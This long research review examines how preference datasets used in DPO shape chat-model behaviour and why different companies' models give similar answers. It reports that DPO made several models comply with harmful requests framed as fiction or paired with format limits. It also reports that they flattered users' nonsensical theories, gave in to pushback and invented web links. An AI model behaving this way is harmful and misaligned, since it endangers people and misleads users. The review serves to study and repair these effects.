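If four of a cluster's ten features are active only in the chosen answer and one is active only in the rejected answer, the cluster scores 0.3. A positive average means the dataset favours the concept, so the model should express it more after training.

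Averages over the whole dataset can hide local patterns, so the researchers also sorted the pairs into 512 groups by the concepts that appear in either answer, ignoring which answer won. If they had grouped the pairs by the winning concept, each group would have shown a preference for that concept by construction. They then looked for concepts that the labels favour more strongly inside a group than outside it.

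To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci with DPO and compared its answers before and after. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the clusters changed (R² = 0.9). Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58), partly because some kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data. The test prompts came from Dolci itself, so the 90% figure may be lower for prompts unlike those in the dataset.

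### What the pairs did to several base models

The method flagged a group of pairs that reward compliance with harmful requests. In many of them, the user presents the request as fiction, and the chosen answer complies while the rejected one declines. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B all complied with harmful requests more often after DPO than before. Before DPO, one model refused to describe an illegally modified automatic handgun for a thriller; afterwards, it tried to help.

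Some of this change was useful, because the models also refused fewer harmless requests. DPO seems to have made them less likely to refuse in general. The problem may not be specific to Dolci. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the 70B model was trained on the Tülu 3 mixture, although the research paper lists Dolci for all four models.

Ai2's earlier results contain a similar pattern. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the 8B Tülu 3 model refused less often after DPO in four of seven categories and more often in one. It refused 85% of misinformation requests, down from 100%. The changes were smaller on a second safety test.

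Bhalla and colleagues found other side effects in Llama 3.1 8B, the only model on which they tested them:

- Asked for resources on sensitive topics, the model gave many more web links, almost all of them invented.
- It praised users who proposed nonsensical theories in physics.
- It became more willing to write questionable fan fiction, including a genre in which a character's flatulence kills the fish in a pond.
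- It got better at recognising which benchmark a question came from.

Few developers would think to test for most of these. Scores on standard flattery tests barely changed after DPO, because the model already scored high on them and the new flattery was confined to physics. This doesn't necessarily contradict Blank and colleagues' finding that models gave in to pushback much more often. The two groups used different tests and mostly different models, and a model can give in more often without praising its users more.

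A broader test is consistent with the safety results. After each stage of training, researchers gave Olmo 3 7B nearly 44,000 questions, each an implicit choice between two of 265 values. Safety-related values strengthened during instruction SFT, weakened during DPO, and changed little during the reinforcement learning that followed.

The same researchers tried to predict such shifts from the data for several models, using gradients, internal activity or text embeddings. Their predictions usually beat chance, but accuracy varied by method and dataset, and they call their results somewhat inconclusive. Much of what they predicted may be a single tendency, since values often rise and fall with a model's readiness to refuse. They could not predict the size of a shift.

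### What removing or relabelling pairs repaired

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) provides the clearest success, tracing a change in the behaviour of OLMo 2 7B, Olmo 3's predecessor, to particular pairs in the model's training data. Before DPO, the model refused requests such as writing false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request, but often complied if the user added an instruction about format, such as a limit of 50 words.

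The researchers collected 150 prompts that the model refused before DPO and answered afterwards. They fed both responses to each prompt into the SFT model and recorded its average internal activity for each response. They then subtracted the activity for the refusal from the activity for the compliant answer, and averaged the differences over the prompts to get a direction representing the change in behaviour. They also computed a direction for every training pair by subtracting the activity for the rejected answer from the activity for the chosen one. They considered the pairs whose directions were closest to that of the behaviour change to be its most likely causes.

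Then they edited the data and repeated DPO:

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 suspects | 63% |
| Swap the labels on the same 30,000 | 78% |
| Remove the data of the four worst of 20 source models | 84% |

Removing the suspect pairs did not hurt results on mathematics, instruction-following or harmless requests, while swapping their labels slightly lowered the mathematics score. Once the direction was known, ranking the pairs cost about $30 in computing, compared with roughly $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for an LLM judge, both of which corrected the model's behaviour less.

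The highest-ranked pairs look mislabelled. In each of the top five, the chosen answer complies with an explicit or demeaning request and the rejected one declines. But in the five lowest-ranked pairs, the refusal is the chosen answer. The dataset thus contains some pairs that favour compliance and others that favour refusal, and the ranking doesn't explain why the model learned to comply. Tülu 3's mixture has many pairs that reward following format instructions exactly. If OLMo 2's data does too, those pairs may have helped make the model more likely to comply when a harmful request came with such an instruction, but Goodfire did not test this.

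For Dolci, Bhalla and colleagues compared filtering with several other repairs. The most successful changes the reward instead of the data:

new reward(y) = reward(y) − λ × s(y)

Here s(y) measures how strongly an answer expresses the unwanted concept, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Removing pairs can at best stop a model from learning a concept, while a large enough λ can teach the model to avoid it. Reversing the sign of the correction strengthens the concept instead. This method, which the researchers call reward shaping, was the only one that fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests in all four models without also raising refusals of harmless ones. It kept much of DPO's improvement on other benchmarks.

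DPO increased the use of bold text, tables, emojis, dashes and horizontal lines. Reward shaping and removing individual tokens from training both brought formatting close to its level before DPO. Targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too, so a developer who wants fewer emojis may also get fewer tables.

Narrower behaviours were harder to repair. The number of invented links fell significantly but stayed above its level before DPO. For physics flattery, fan fiction and benchmark recognition, the improvements were too small to distinguish from chance. The model still became more likely to write fan fiction after the team removed the matching preference pairs. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data. DPO can apparently strengthen a behaviour the model already has, even without preference pairs that show it.

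Ai2 (2026) accepts that some of the safety loss came from Dolci's pairs and presents the work as a reason to publish such data. If the dataset had been closed, outsiders could have measured the change in behaviour, but they could not have removed the suspect pairs and repeated the training.

### Where filtering fails

Blank and colleagues applied the method from the OLMo 2 study to Olmo 3's habit of giving in to users. Removing up to 60,000 suspect pairs, almost a quarter of Dolci, hardly changed how often the model gave in. Selecting pairs to encourage the habit worked little better than choosing them at random. In the most favourable of several settings, 25,000 selected pairs raised the rate by less than 3 percentage points more than 25,000 random pairs did.

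About 75,000 randomly selected delta pairs were enough to produce the full effect. The habit therefore does not depend on a few bad examples, and a developer could discard most of Dolci without removing it. Changing the teacher models works better. Blank and colleagues advise having the chosen and rejected answers written by models that give in about equally often, or drawing the answers from a large pool.

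Filtering can fail at the SFT stage as well. In a July 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, Rosser and Lee described trying to remove seven habits from a small version of Olmo 3. They trained the model on 25,000 SFT examples, about 1% of Ai2's set for its reasoning models. They ranked the examples with an LLM judge and with methods based on the model's internals or its gradients, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again.

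Removing the examples suspected of causing a habit clearly affected only one habit, refusing harmful requests and steering the user elsewhere. For bold text, both-sides framing, a liberal lean and most of the other habits, targeted removal worked about as well as removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contain phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10% most suspect examples did not make such phrases less common in the model's answers. Even deleting the bold markers from every example left the share of answers with bold text unchanged.

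The ranking methods worked when tested on 6,000 harmful and 6,000 harmless examples. The LLM judge found 97% of the harmful ones, and removing those eliminated the bad behaviour. Rosser and Lee suspect instead that the base model had already learned many of these habits as parts of an assistant's character, and that almost any chat training brings them out together. Training only on programming problems produced nearly all of these habits, some more weakly, but did not increase refusals.

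Results from Olmo 3's base model give this explanation some support. Before SFT, the model goes through an extra pretraining stage that includes Tülu 3 data. Filtering worked somewhat better when Rosser and Lee started from an earlier version without this stage. Their experiment did not involve preference pairs. It also used only a sample of the data and trained a small set of added parameters, so full SFT might behave differently.

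| Habit | Stage | Data removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance with a format instruction, OLMo 2 | DPO | 8% | Down 63% |
| Giving in to pushback, Olmo 3 | DPO | Up to 23% | Little change |
| Refusal, small Olmo 3 | SFT | 10–25% | Clearly reduced |
| Bold text, small Olmo 3 | SFT | 10–25% | About the same as random removal |

Both successes in the table concern refusal. Refusals are easy to recognise, and many of Ai2's preference pairs contrast a refusal with a compliant answer. The habit of giving in to users comes from slight differences spread over tens of thousands of pairs, and no single pair shows it. Reading or ranking individual pairs will therefore tend to miss the source of such a bias.

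### Preference pairs in the recipes of late 2026

Preference pairs now account for a smaller share of open post-training, since recipes such as Olmo 3's follow DPO with reinforcement learning on checkable problems. *Tulu 3* introduced this stage, calling it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and used about 30,000 prompts on mathematics and precise instructions. Where no program can check the answer, developers use reward models or LLM judges.

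Reinforcement learning does not erase what the model learned from the preference pairs. Olmo 3's rate of giving in to users stayed roughly level through this later stage, and its values changed little. A program that checks for the right number rewards a polite answer and a flattering one equally, so it doesn't train the model out of habits it learned earlier. Preference data can therefore continue to shape a model's manner even when most of the computing goes to checkable problems.

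DPO also remains in use for practical reasons. In October 2026, Curci and colleagues described it as cheaper than on-policy training, effective where answers cannot be checked, and better preparation for training with verifiable rewards than SFT alone. It is hard to tell how many other recent models learned from Tülu 3 or Dolci. Blank and colleagues had to limit their study to Ai2's two model families because few developers release both their post-training data and intermediate versions of their models.

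Counting downloads of the datasets would miss part of the influence. A developer who makes delta pairs with Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B uses none of Ai2's data, but still trains a model to resemble the larger Qwen model more than the smaller one. Hugging Face made pairs this way for SmolLM3, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3, so the two models share a source of preferences even where they have no training pairs in common.

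## Infinity-Chat: measuring how much preference training adds to similarity

Two models that share a source of preferences may still answer differently, so researchers have to compare their answers to test for similarity. Many now use Infinity-Chat, a collection of real questions with no single right answer. Some studies compare finished models with one another, and others follow one model through each stage of post-training.

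### Similar answers from different companies' models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues built Infinity-Chat from WildChat for *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). They took 37,426 short English questions that users had sent to GPT-4 and used GPT-4o to pick out the 26,070 that allow many good answers. More than half ask for creative writing, such as a joke about electric vehicles, and others ask for ideas, explanations or opinions. People checked a sample of 100 questions, and a majority judged 89 open-ended.

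The researchers had more than 70 open and closed models answer 100 of the questions 50 times each, at settings that allow plenty of randomness. They converted the answers to embeddings and measured output similarity as the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated texts.

When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 was almost as similar to OpenAI's GPT-4o (0.81) as to Alibaba's Qwen-Max (0.82). Asked to describe a line of slim iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

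Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text from other models, and also mention overlapping alignment training. They tested none of these explanations and note that companies keep the training details of many models secret.

### Choosing a baseline

A similarity of 0.8 looks extreme next to the 0.1 to 0.2 scored by answers to unrelated questions, partly because any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues call the unrelated pairs a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

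In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) built a stricter baseline from the answers of 43 of the original models. They looked for pairs that answer the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified these pairs first by grouping the embeddings, and then separately by having a language model label each answer's main idea. The median similarity was 0.72 with the embedding method, with 32% of pairs above 0.8, and 0.70 with the labeling method, with 20% above 0.8.

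In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8 even under a sampling method meant to add variety. That is two to three times the rate for answers that express different ideas, so some unusual similarity remains. However, the least similar models averaged 0.71, about the same as those answers.

*Artificial Hivemind* also pools 50 answers from each of 25 models to the same question, takes the 50 most similar answers, and counts how many models wrote them. The average is about 8. It would be 1 if each model's answers resembled only its own, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the models were indistinguishable.

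They also corrected the original study's best-known example, in which metaphors about time seemed to form two groups, rivers and weavers. Of the 43 models' answers, 90% mention a river and only 3% mention weaving, so the models converge on one image rather than two. In a separate test of 12 topics, time was also among the least varied. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a human baseline to show whether models do so more often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

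The choice of baseline matters even when questions have right answers. If two models each get 70% of a test right and their errors are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of questions. But if half the questions are easy, with 95% accuracy, and half are hard, with 45%, that figure rises to 70.5%, even if the models' errors are independent within each half.

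Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, added question difficulty to the baseline for agreement among 72 models on a multiple-choice test. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. The result also depended on the choice of models. When the researchers estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models no longer seemed correlated, because any question they all missed was counted as hard. The correlation returned as the researchers added other companies' models.

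Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so researchers must justify their choice of baseline in advance. It is still unclear what baseline would suit free text. On Infinity-Chat, the counterpart of an easy question would be a prompt with an obvious answer, which even unrelated models would tend to give.

### Reward models where people disagree

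Preference training could make answers more similar if reward models score one good answer above others that people like equally well. To study this, Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements on 50 Infinity-Chat questions. For each question, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of ten pairs of answers. HelpSteer3, by comparison, kept three judgements per pair.

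The researchers then measured how well model scores followed the average human rating. They tested six reward models that rank highly on RewardBench, four LLM judges, and 56 language models, whose scores were based on the probability they assigned to each answer. In all three groups, scores correlated less with human ratings when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them.

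Suppose half of the raters prefer a solemn poem and half prefer a funny one. The two poems will have similar average ratings, so a well-calibrated reward model should score them about equally. If the reward model scores the solemn poem slightly higher, every developer who uses it will push their models towards solemn poems.

Part of the fall in correlation is a statistical effect, though. If individual ratings of an answer have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.2. A scorer that gave every answer its true average rating would correlate at 0.93 with the measured averages if the true averages had a standard deviation of 0.5, but at only 0.71 if the answers were so similar that this standard deviation was 0.2.

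The correlations also don't show whether different reward models favour the same answer, which would have to be true if separate reward models were making chat models alike. Christian and colleagues found that ten reward models agreed with one another more than with people, but the study tested names and concepts rather than full answers.

### Similarity at each stage of training

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) repeated the Infinity-Chat measurement after each training stage of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, using the same 100 questions, sampling settings and embedding model as Jiang and colleagues. The table gives the average similarity between one model's answers to the same question.

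| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that answers have already converged after SFT and that the later stages add only a little similarity. This describes Olmo 3 better than Tülu 3. DPO removed about a third of the dissimilarity (1 minus similarity) that remained after SFT in the Tülu models, compared with 13–15% in the Olmo models.

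The contrast is sharper against the stricter baseline, the 0.70–0.72 similarity that Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas. After SFT, the Tülu models were close to this level, and most of the excess appeared with DPO. The Olmo models were already well above it before DPO. The comparison is rough because the baseline comes from other models' answers.

The questions that produced the most similar answers after SFT were nearly the same ones that did so after later training, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 between stages. Later training thus raised similarity generally rather than making answers converge on a new set of questions. The models also used more formatting, such as bold text, after reinforcement learning, so some of the later similarity may be in layout rather than ideas.

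These figures start at SFT, so they can't show what share of the total change DPO causes. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) started from the Olmo 3 7B base model. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far the average distance between embeddings fell at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Version of Olmo 3 7B | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
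|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Think (reasons first) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |

DPO accounts for about a third of the loss of variety in the Instruct version but very little in the Think version, where SFT had left less variety to remove. The effect of a preference dataset therefore depends on the model's earlier training. Versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of its variety but were much less accurate on school mathematics.

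Some of the lost variety was among incorrect answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, more than 90% of the loss disappeared on one set of programming problems, but 83% of it remained on a test of following precise instructions.

Zephyr gives more direct evidence about UltraFeedback. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), a study by an independent researcher, grouped ten answers to each question by shared word pairs and counted how often all ten fell into one group. The rate was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO on UltraFeedback. For Tülu 3 it was 0.5%. Liu attributes the uniform answers to DPO and the difference between the two models to their training recipes. But the questions came from TruthfulQA, which Zephyr's preference data included and Tülu 3's did not, so Zephyr's answers may have been more uniform partly because it had been trained on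 those questions.

### Preferences already in the SFT data

Human or AI preferences can influence a model before DPO, through the text it imitates during SFT. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the Think version's SFT data consists of about 2.3 million examples written by two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The Instruct version starts from the resulting model and trains on about 2.2 million more examples, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 among the sources. OpenAI's models and DeepSeek R1 had already gone through preference training, so a model that copies their answers can pick up the preferred style without seeing any preference pairs. A stage-by-stage measurement will attribute this effect to SFT, and the rise in similarity at DPO may therefore understate the influence of preferences.

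An experiment by Fortier and colleagues partly avoids this problem. They trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 examples from LIMA, a small set of mostly human-written answers, plus 30 metaphors of the form "X is a Y". None of these metaphors used the five test topics or the images the model was likely to produce for them. The model still favoured one image for four of the five topics, such as a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia. They used no preference pairs, although Claude wrote the 30 metaphors and Tülu 3's reward model helped them choose which saved version of the model to test.

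The researchers then added one metaphor about each test topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the model's most common image, that image appeared in 48–92% of the answers. When the metaphor used the sixth most common image, it appeared in only 1–12%. Food images, such as time as a sandwich, never appeared.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their results limit this claim, because the sandwich metaphor took hold after five to seven repetitions. A real SFT dataset can repeat a stylistic habit thousands of times, and they didn't test repetition on that scale.

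They also looked for convergence in base models. A plain prompt that began "Here is a metaphor about" the topic produced varied answers. The answers became much more uniform when the prompt first included "Sure! Happy to help.", as a chat assistant might say. The table shows the most common image for each topic with the longer prompt.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
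| Time | River (87%) | Thief (85%) | Thief (76%) |
| Doubt | Shadow (51%) | Shadow (30%) | Shadow (37%) |
| Language | Bridge (21%) | Bridge (56%) | Bridge (43%) |
| Hope | Light (33%) | Candle (29%) | Lighthouse (34%) |
| Nostalgia | Time machine (30%) | Blanket (31%) | Ghost (16%) |

All three base models used the same image for doubt and for language, so two models can produce the same idea without sharing preference data. However, base models may have been trained on some post-training text. Olmo 3's last pretraining stage includes Tülu 3 data, and Fortier and colleagues suspect that Qwen3's pretraining also included many assistant-style examples.

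### Similarity between models at each stage

The stage measurements so far concern similarity within one model, which can rise without making that model more like any other. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) compares different models. It began in July 2026 with 44 models and covered 105 by October. Each model answers 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", with one word, eight times per prompt. Because the census counts exact matches, it avoids the disputes over embeddings.

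The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree and "hammer" 95% of the time when asked for a tool. When asked to pick a word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models with published records of the first examples that people gave. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of those categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first answers. Only 31% of people named oak first. The comparison isn't exact, because the people were mostly US students around 2004 and listed several examples instead of giving one.

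The census scores a model by its average surprisal, which for a single answer is

−log₂(share of other models' answers that match)

with a small adjustment for answers that no other model gave. An answer that half of the field gives scores 1 bit, and one that a quarter gives scores 2. A lower average means that a model's choices are more typical. Parikh scored each training stage of three open models against the 105-model field.

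| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

SFT brought all three models much closer to the field. DPO accounted for 7% of the larger Olmo model's total movement and 15% of the smaller one's, and it moved Tülu 3 slightly away from the field. These shares may be too low, because base models often fail to answer in one word, which inflates their scores. Parikh therefore also compared the probabilities the models assigned to the field's most common answers. The base models already ranked the field's most common answer first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, and SFT did not raise that share.

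DPO made Tülu 3's answers to Infinity-Chat questions much more alike, but it barely changed the variety of the model's one-word answers and did not bring them closer to other models' answers. DPO may have standardised how Tülu 3 writes more than which ideas it chooses. If so, measuring one-word answers would miss much of the effect of shared preference data, because that data often rewards length and formatting.

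None of these studies compared models trained on the same preference pairs with models trained on separate ones, a control suggested by the work of Bommasani and colleagues. The census compares Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 with models whose preference data is mostly unknown, so even a large increase in similarity at DPO would not have shown that shared pairs were responsible.

Parikh tracked one shared answer, "serendipity", through Olmo 3.1 32B's training. The base model never gave the word in 199 valid answers. After SFT it was the most common answer, at 14%, but preference training reduced its share to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. The SFT data includes a simulated tool that returns random words, most often "serendipity", though this doesn't prove that the tool caused the model to favor the word.

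## Closed models: whether common preferences explain their similarity

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release neither the preference data nor the reward models behind their leading chat models, so outsiders cannot run the kind of experiment that traced Olmo 3's habits to its preference pairs. The Infinity-Chat measurements show that these closed models resemble one another and open models. When used as judges, they also make some of the same errors, such as favoring flattery.

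If common preferences partly explain why closed models are similar, developers may have trained on the same public datasets, used one another's models as judges, or hired the same annotation companies. They may also have collected similar data independently, because raters everywhere like similar answers. The evidence for all of these explanations is indirect.

### Public data in Llama 2's reward models

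Among large developers, Meta has given the fullest account of its preference data. *Llama 2* (2023) lists the comparisons available for training Llama 2 Chat's reward models. Meta released the chat model's weights but kept the reward models and its own comparisons private.

| Source | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Meta's annotators | 1,418,091 |
| StackExchange | 1,038,480 |
| OpenAI's summarisation data | 176,625 |
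| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 166,353 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 74,882 |
| Synthetic GPT-J data | 33,139 |
| OpenAI's WebGPT | 13,333 |

Public sources supply just over half of the total, but Meta used different proportions to train each of its two reward models. It trained the helpfulness model on all of its own helpfulness comparisons and an equal amount of data from its safety comparisons and the public datasets. It trained the safety model on all of its own safety comparisons and all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, with helpfulness data making up the remaining 10%. The choices of Anthropic's crowdworkers therefore helped determine what Meta's model learned to refuse.

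Meta could afford to collect its own comparisons, but it also used public ones, at first as a stopgap while its annotators worked. It kept them afterwards because it saw no harm from them and thought their variety might stop the chat model from exploiting weaknesses in the reward. For SFT, by contrast, Meta set aside millions of outside example answers and got better results with 27,540 of its own.

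Whether Meta continued the practice is unknown. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their alignment data, found no related information in Meta's later work. OpenAI and Anthropic created several of the datasets on Meta's list and presumably used them for their own early models, but that is little evidence about the models they sell now.

The main reason to doubt this route is how much data the leading labs buy. By 2025 each was spending roughly $1 billion a year on annotation, according to *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025). That would pay for 2,000 of the small preference-data contracts that Lambert prices at $500,000 each, although the total also covers other kinds of annotation. HH-RLHF would be a tiny part of such a collection, and its answers come from a model that is very weak by current standards.

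Meta's tests also suggest that public preference data is a poor substitute for a developer's own. Two public reward models, SteamSHP-XL and one from the Open Assistant project, predicted the choices of Meta's helpfulness annotators only 52.8% and 53.8% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Meta's own helpfulness model was right 63.2% of the time. The public models were small, so their low accuracy may be partly due to limited ability rather than different preferences.

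### Claude as a grader for DeepSeek

Open developers routinely use another company's model as a judge, as with GPT-4 in UltraFeedback. Evidence that a major lab has done so comes from a rival's accusation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of obtaining more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek, including grading tasks that, in its words, "made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning".

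In such a task, DeepSeek would send Claude an answer and a rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer) and receive a score. If DeepSeek then trained its model to score higher, the model would move towards Claude's judgement without copying Claude's text. The other two campaigns were far larger, with 3.4 million exchanges for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. But Anthropic describes them as attempts to copy skills such as coding and tool use, and does not mention grading.

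Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that 150,000 samples are only a small fraction of what training a language model takes. He expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. He thought a small team was probably experimenting with rubrics, and that a live reinforcement-learning run was extremely unlikely because access was spread over so many accounts. He took the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns more seriously, estimating them at 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in an SFT dataset for Olmo 3.

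Whether 150,000 exchanges are few depends on how DeepSeek used them. If it used them directly as rewards, with 16 answers per prompt, they would cover fewer than 10,000 prompts. But they could be enough to train a reward model, since the Skywork data that produced leading reward models in 2024 has only about 77,000 pairs. Anthropic does not give the number of grading tasks or say whether DeepSeek kept the scores, so neither use can be confirmed or ruled out. Anthropic is also an interested party, since it cites the campaigns in its statement to argue for export controls on chips, and the account data behind its accusation is not public.

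A rubric also limits how much the judge's own taste affects its verdicts. If DeepSeek wrote the criteria, Claude contributed only its reading of them, though that reading can still matter. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. Claude objected to 48% of the responses and the other two to about 36%. Any two judges agreed on 68% to 77% of cases, compared with about 52% if they had objected at random at the same rates. Replacing one judge with another would therefore change the verdict on roughly a quarter to a third of these difficult cases, even with the same rules.

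Claude's work for DeepSeek could make DeepSeek's model more like Claude, but it can't explain why Claude, GPT and Gemini resemble one another. Lambert points out that leading labs generate synthetic data with stronger internal models, which gives them less reason to rely on a competitor's judgement. Providers' terms of service have also long prohibited using their models to build competing ones, though the DeepSeek episode shows that such terms are hard to enforce.

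### Annotation companies with several customers

Much of the human judgement in closed models comes from outside companies. Developers such as Google and OpenAI hire these firms for laborious grading work, according to Palazzolo and Weinberg's *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI*. The firms' customer lists overlap. Mercor's main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Developers of general AI models supplied about 91% of Mercor's $614 million in revenue in the first half of 2026.

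King's *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (New York Post, 2026) reports that Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing, which serve large American developers, have also worked for Chinese labs. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 to win more such customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

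A common supplier could give two developers the same annotators, or annotators with the same training and habits. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news article, follows an unemployed content marketer who uses the name Katya. On Katya's first Mercor project, several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Managers referred to the developer only as "the client". That project ended without warning, and Katya joined another, rating chatbot conversations on how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate. An annotator who moves between projects like this could shape the tone of two competing models without knowing which ones.

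But the customer decides what the annotators look for. Meta wrote separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and NVIDIA's instruction to value code comments and style may have affected a reward model. If two developers give the same annotator opposite instructions about length or refusals, the resulting data should differ. It is unclear, though, how far instructions override an annotator's habits. Meta found that the choice of annotation company for its SFT data could markedly change the resulting model. Suppliers therefore seem to influence the data themselves, and two developers with the same supplier could share that influence.

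Two closed models could also share a preference dataset if a supplier sold the same data to both developers. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that competitors have criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers, and that its chief executive has denied that the company helped them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The reporting establishes that developers share suppliers, but not that they bought the same datasets.

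Developers could measure a contractor's influence by having two contractors label the same pairs, each under the same two sets of guidelines. If the labels changed with the guidelines but hardly at all with the contractor, sharing a contractor would matter little.

### A taste that raters share

Separately collected data can still contain the same preferences, as results in *Llama 2* suggest. GPT-4 was not trained on Meta's comparisons, yet it predicted the choices of Meta's helpfulness annotators 58.6% of the time. Meta's own reward model reached 63.2% and guessing gives 50%, so GPT-4 achieved about two-thirds of that model's improvement over chance. Some of the agreement must come from answers that were plainly better, so the result does not measure shared taste alone.

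Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a specific common taste, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and to believe what is easy to process. Raters may therefore favour conventional text even when a more unusual answer is just as good. The researchers use the probability that a base model gives to an answer as a measure of how typical it is, and write the reward as

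r(y) = u(y) + α × log reference(y)

where u(y) is the answer's real usefulness and α is the weight of the bias. The best policy under the usual training objective is proportional to reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Inserting this reward gives

policy(y) ∝ reference(y) × exp(u(y)/β) × exp((α/β) × log reference(y))

The last factor equals reference(y) raised to the power α/β, so it combines with the first:

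policy(y) ∝ reference(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

The usefulness factor is the same for equally useful answers, so it cancels. This leaves the reference distribution raised to a power greater than 1, which makes likely answers more likely and rare ones rarer. Lowering the sampling temperature has the same effect.

Suppose a model knows three equally good one-word answers and gives them with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With α = 0.57, the results are:

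| | Exponent | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| β = 0.5 | 2.14 | 67.8% | 22.7% | 9.5% |
| β = 0.1 | 6.7 | 96.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% |

The value of 0.57 comes from HelpSteer, whose annotators rated correctness separately from helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the more typical answer received the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and at 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates were lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

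These estimates of α can't be used directly in the formula when answers are long, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the researchers fitted α to the average log-probability per token. The two are the same for a single token, but for a 200-token answer the bias term is 200 times smaller than the formula assumes, so at β = 0.1 the exponent would be about 1.03 instead of 6.7.

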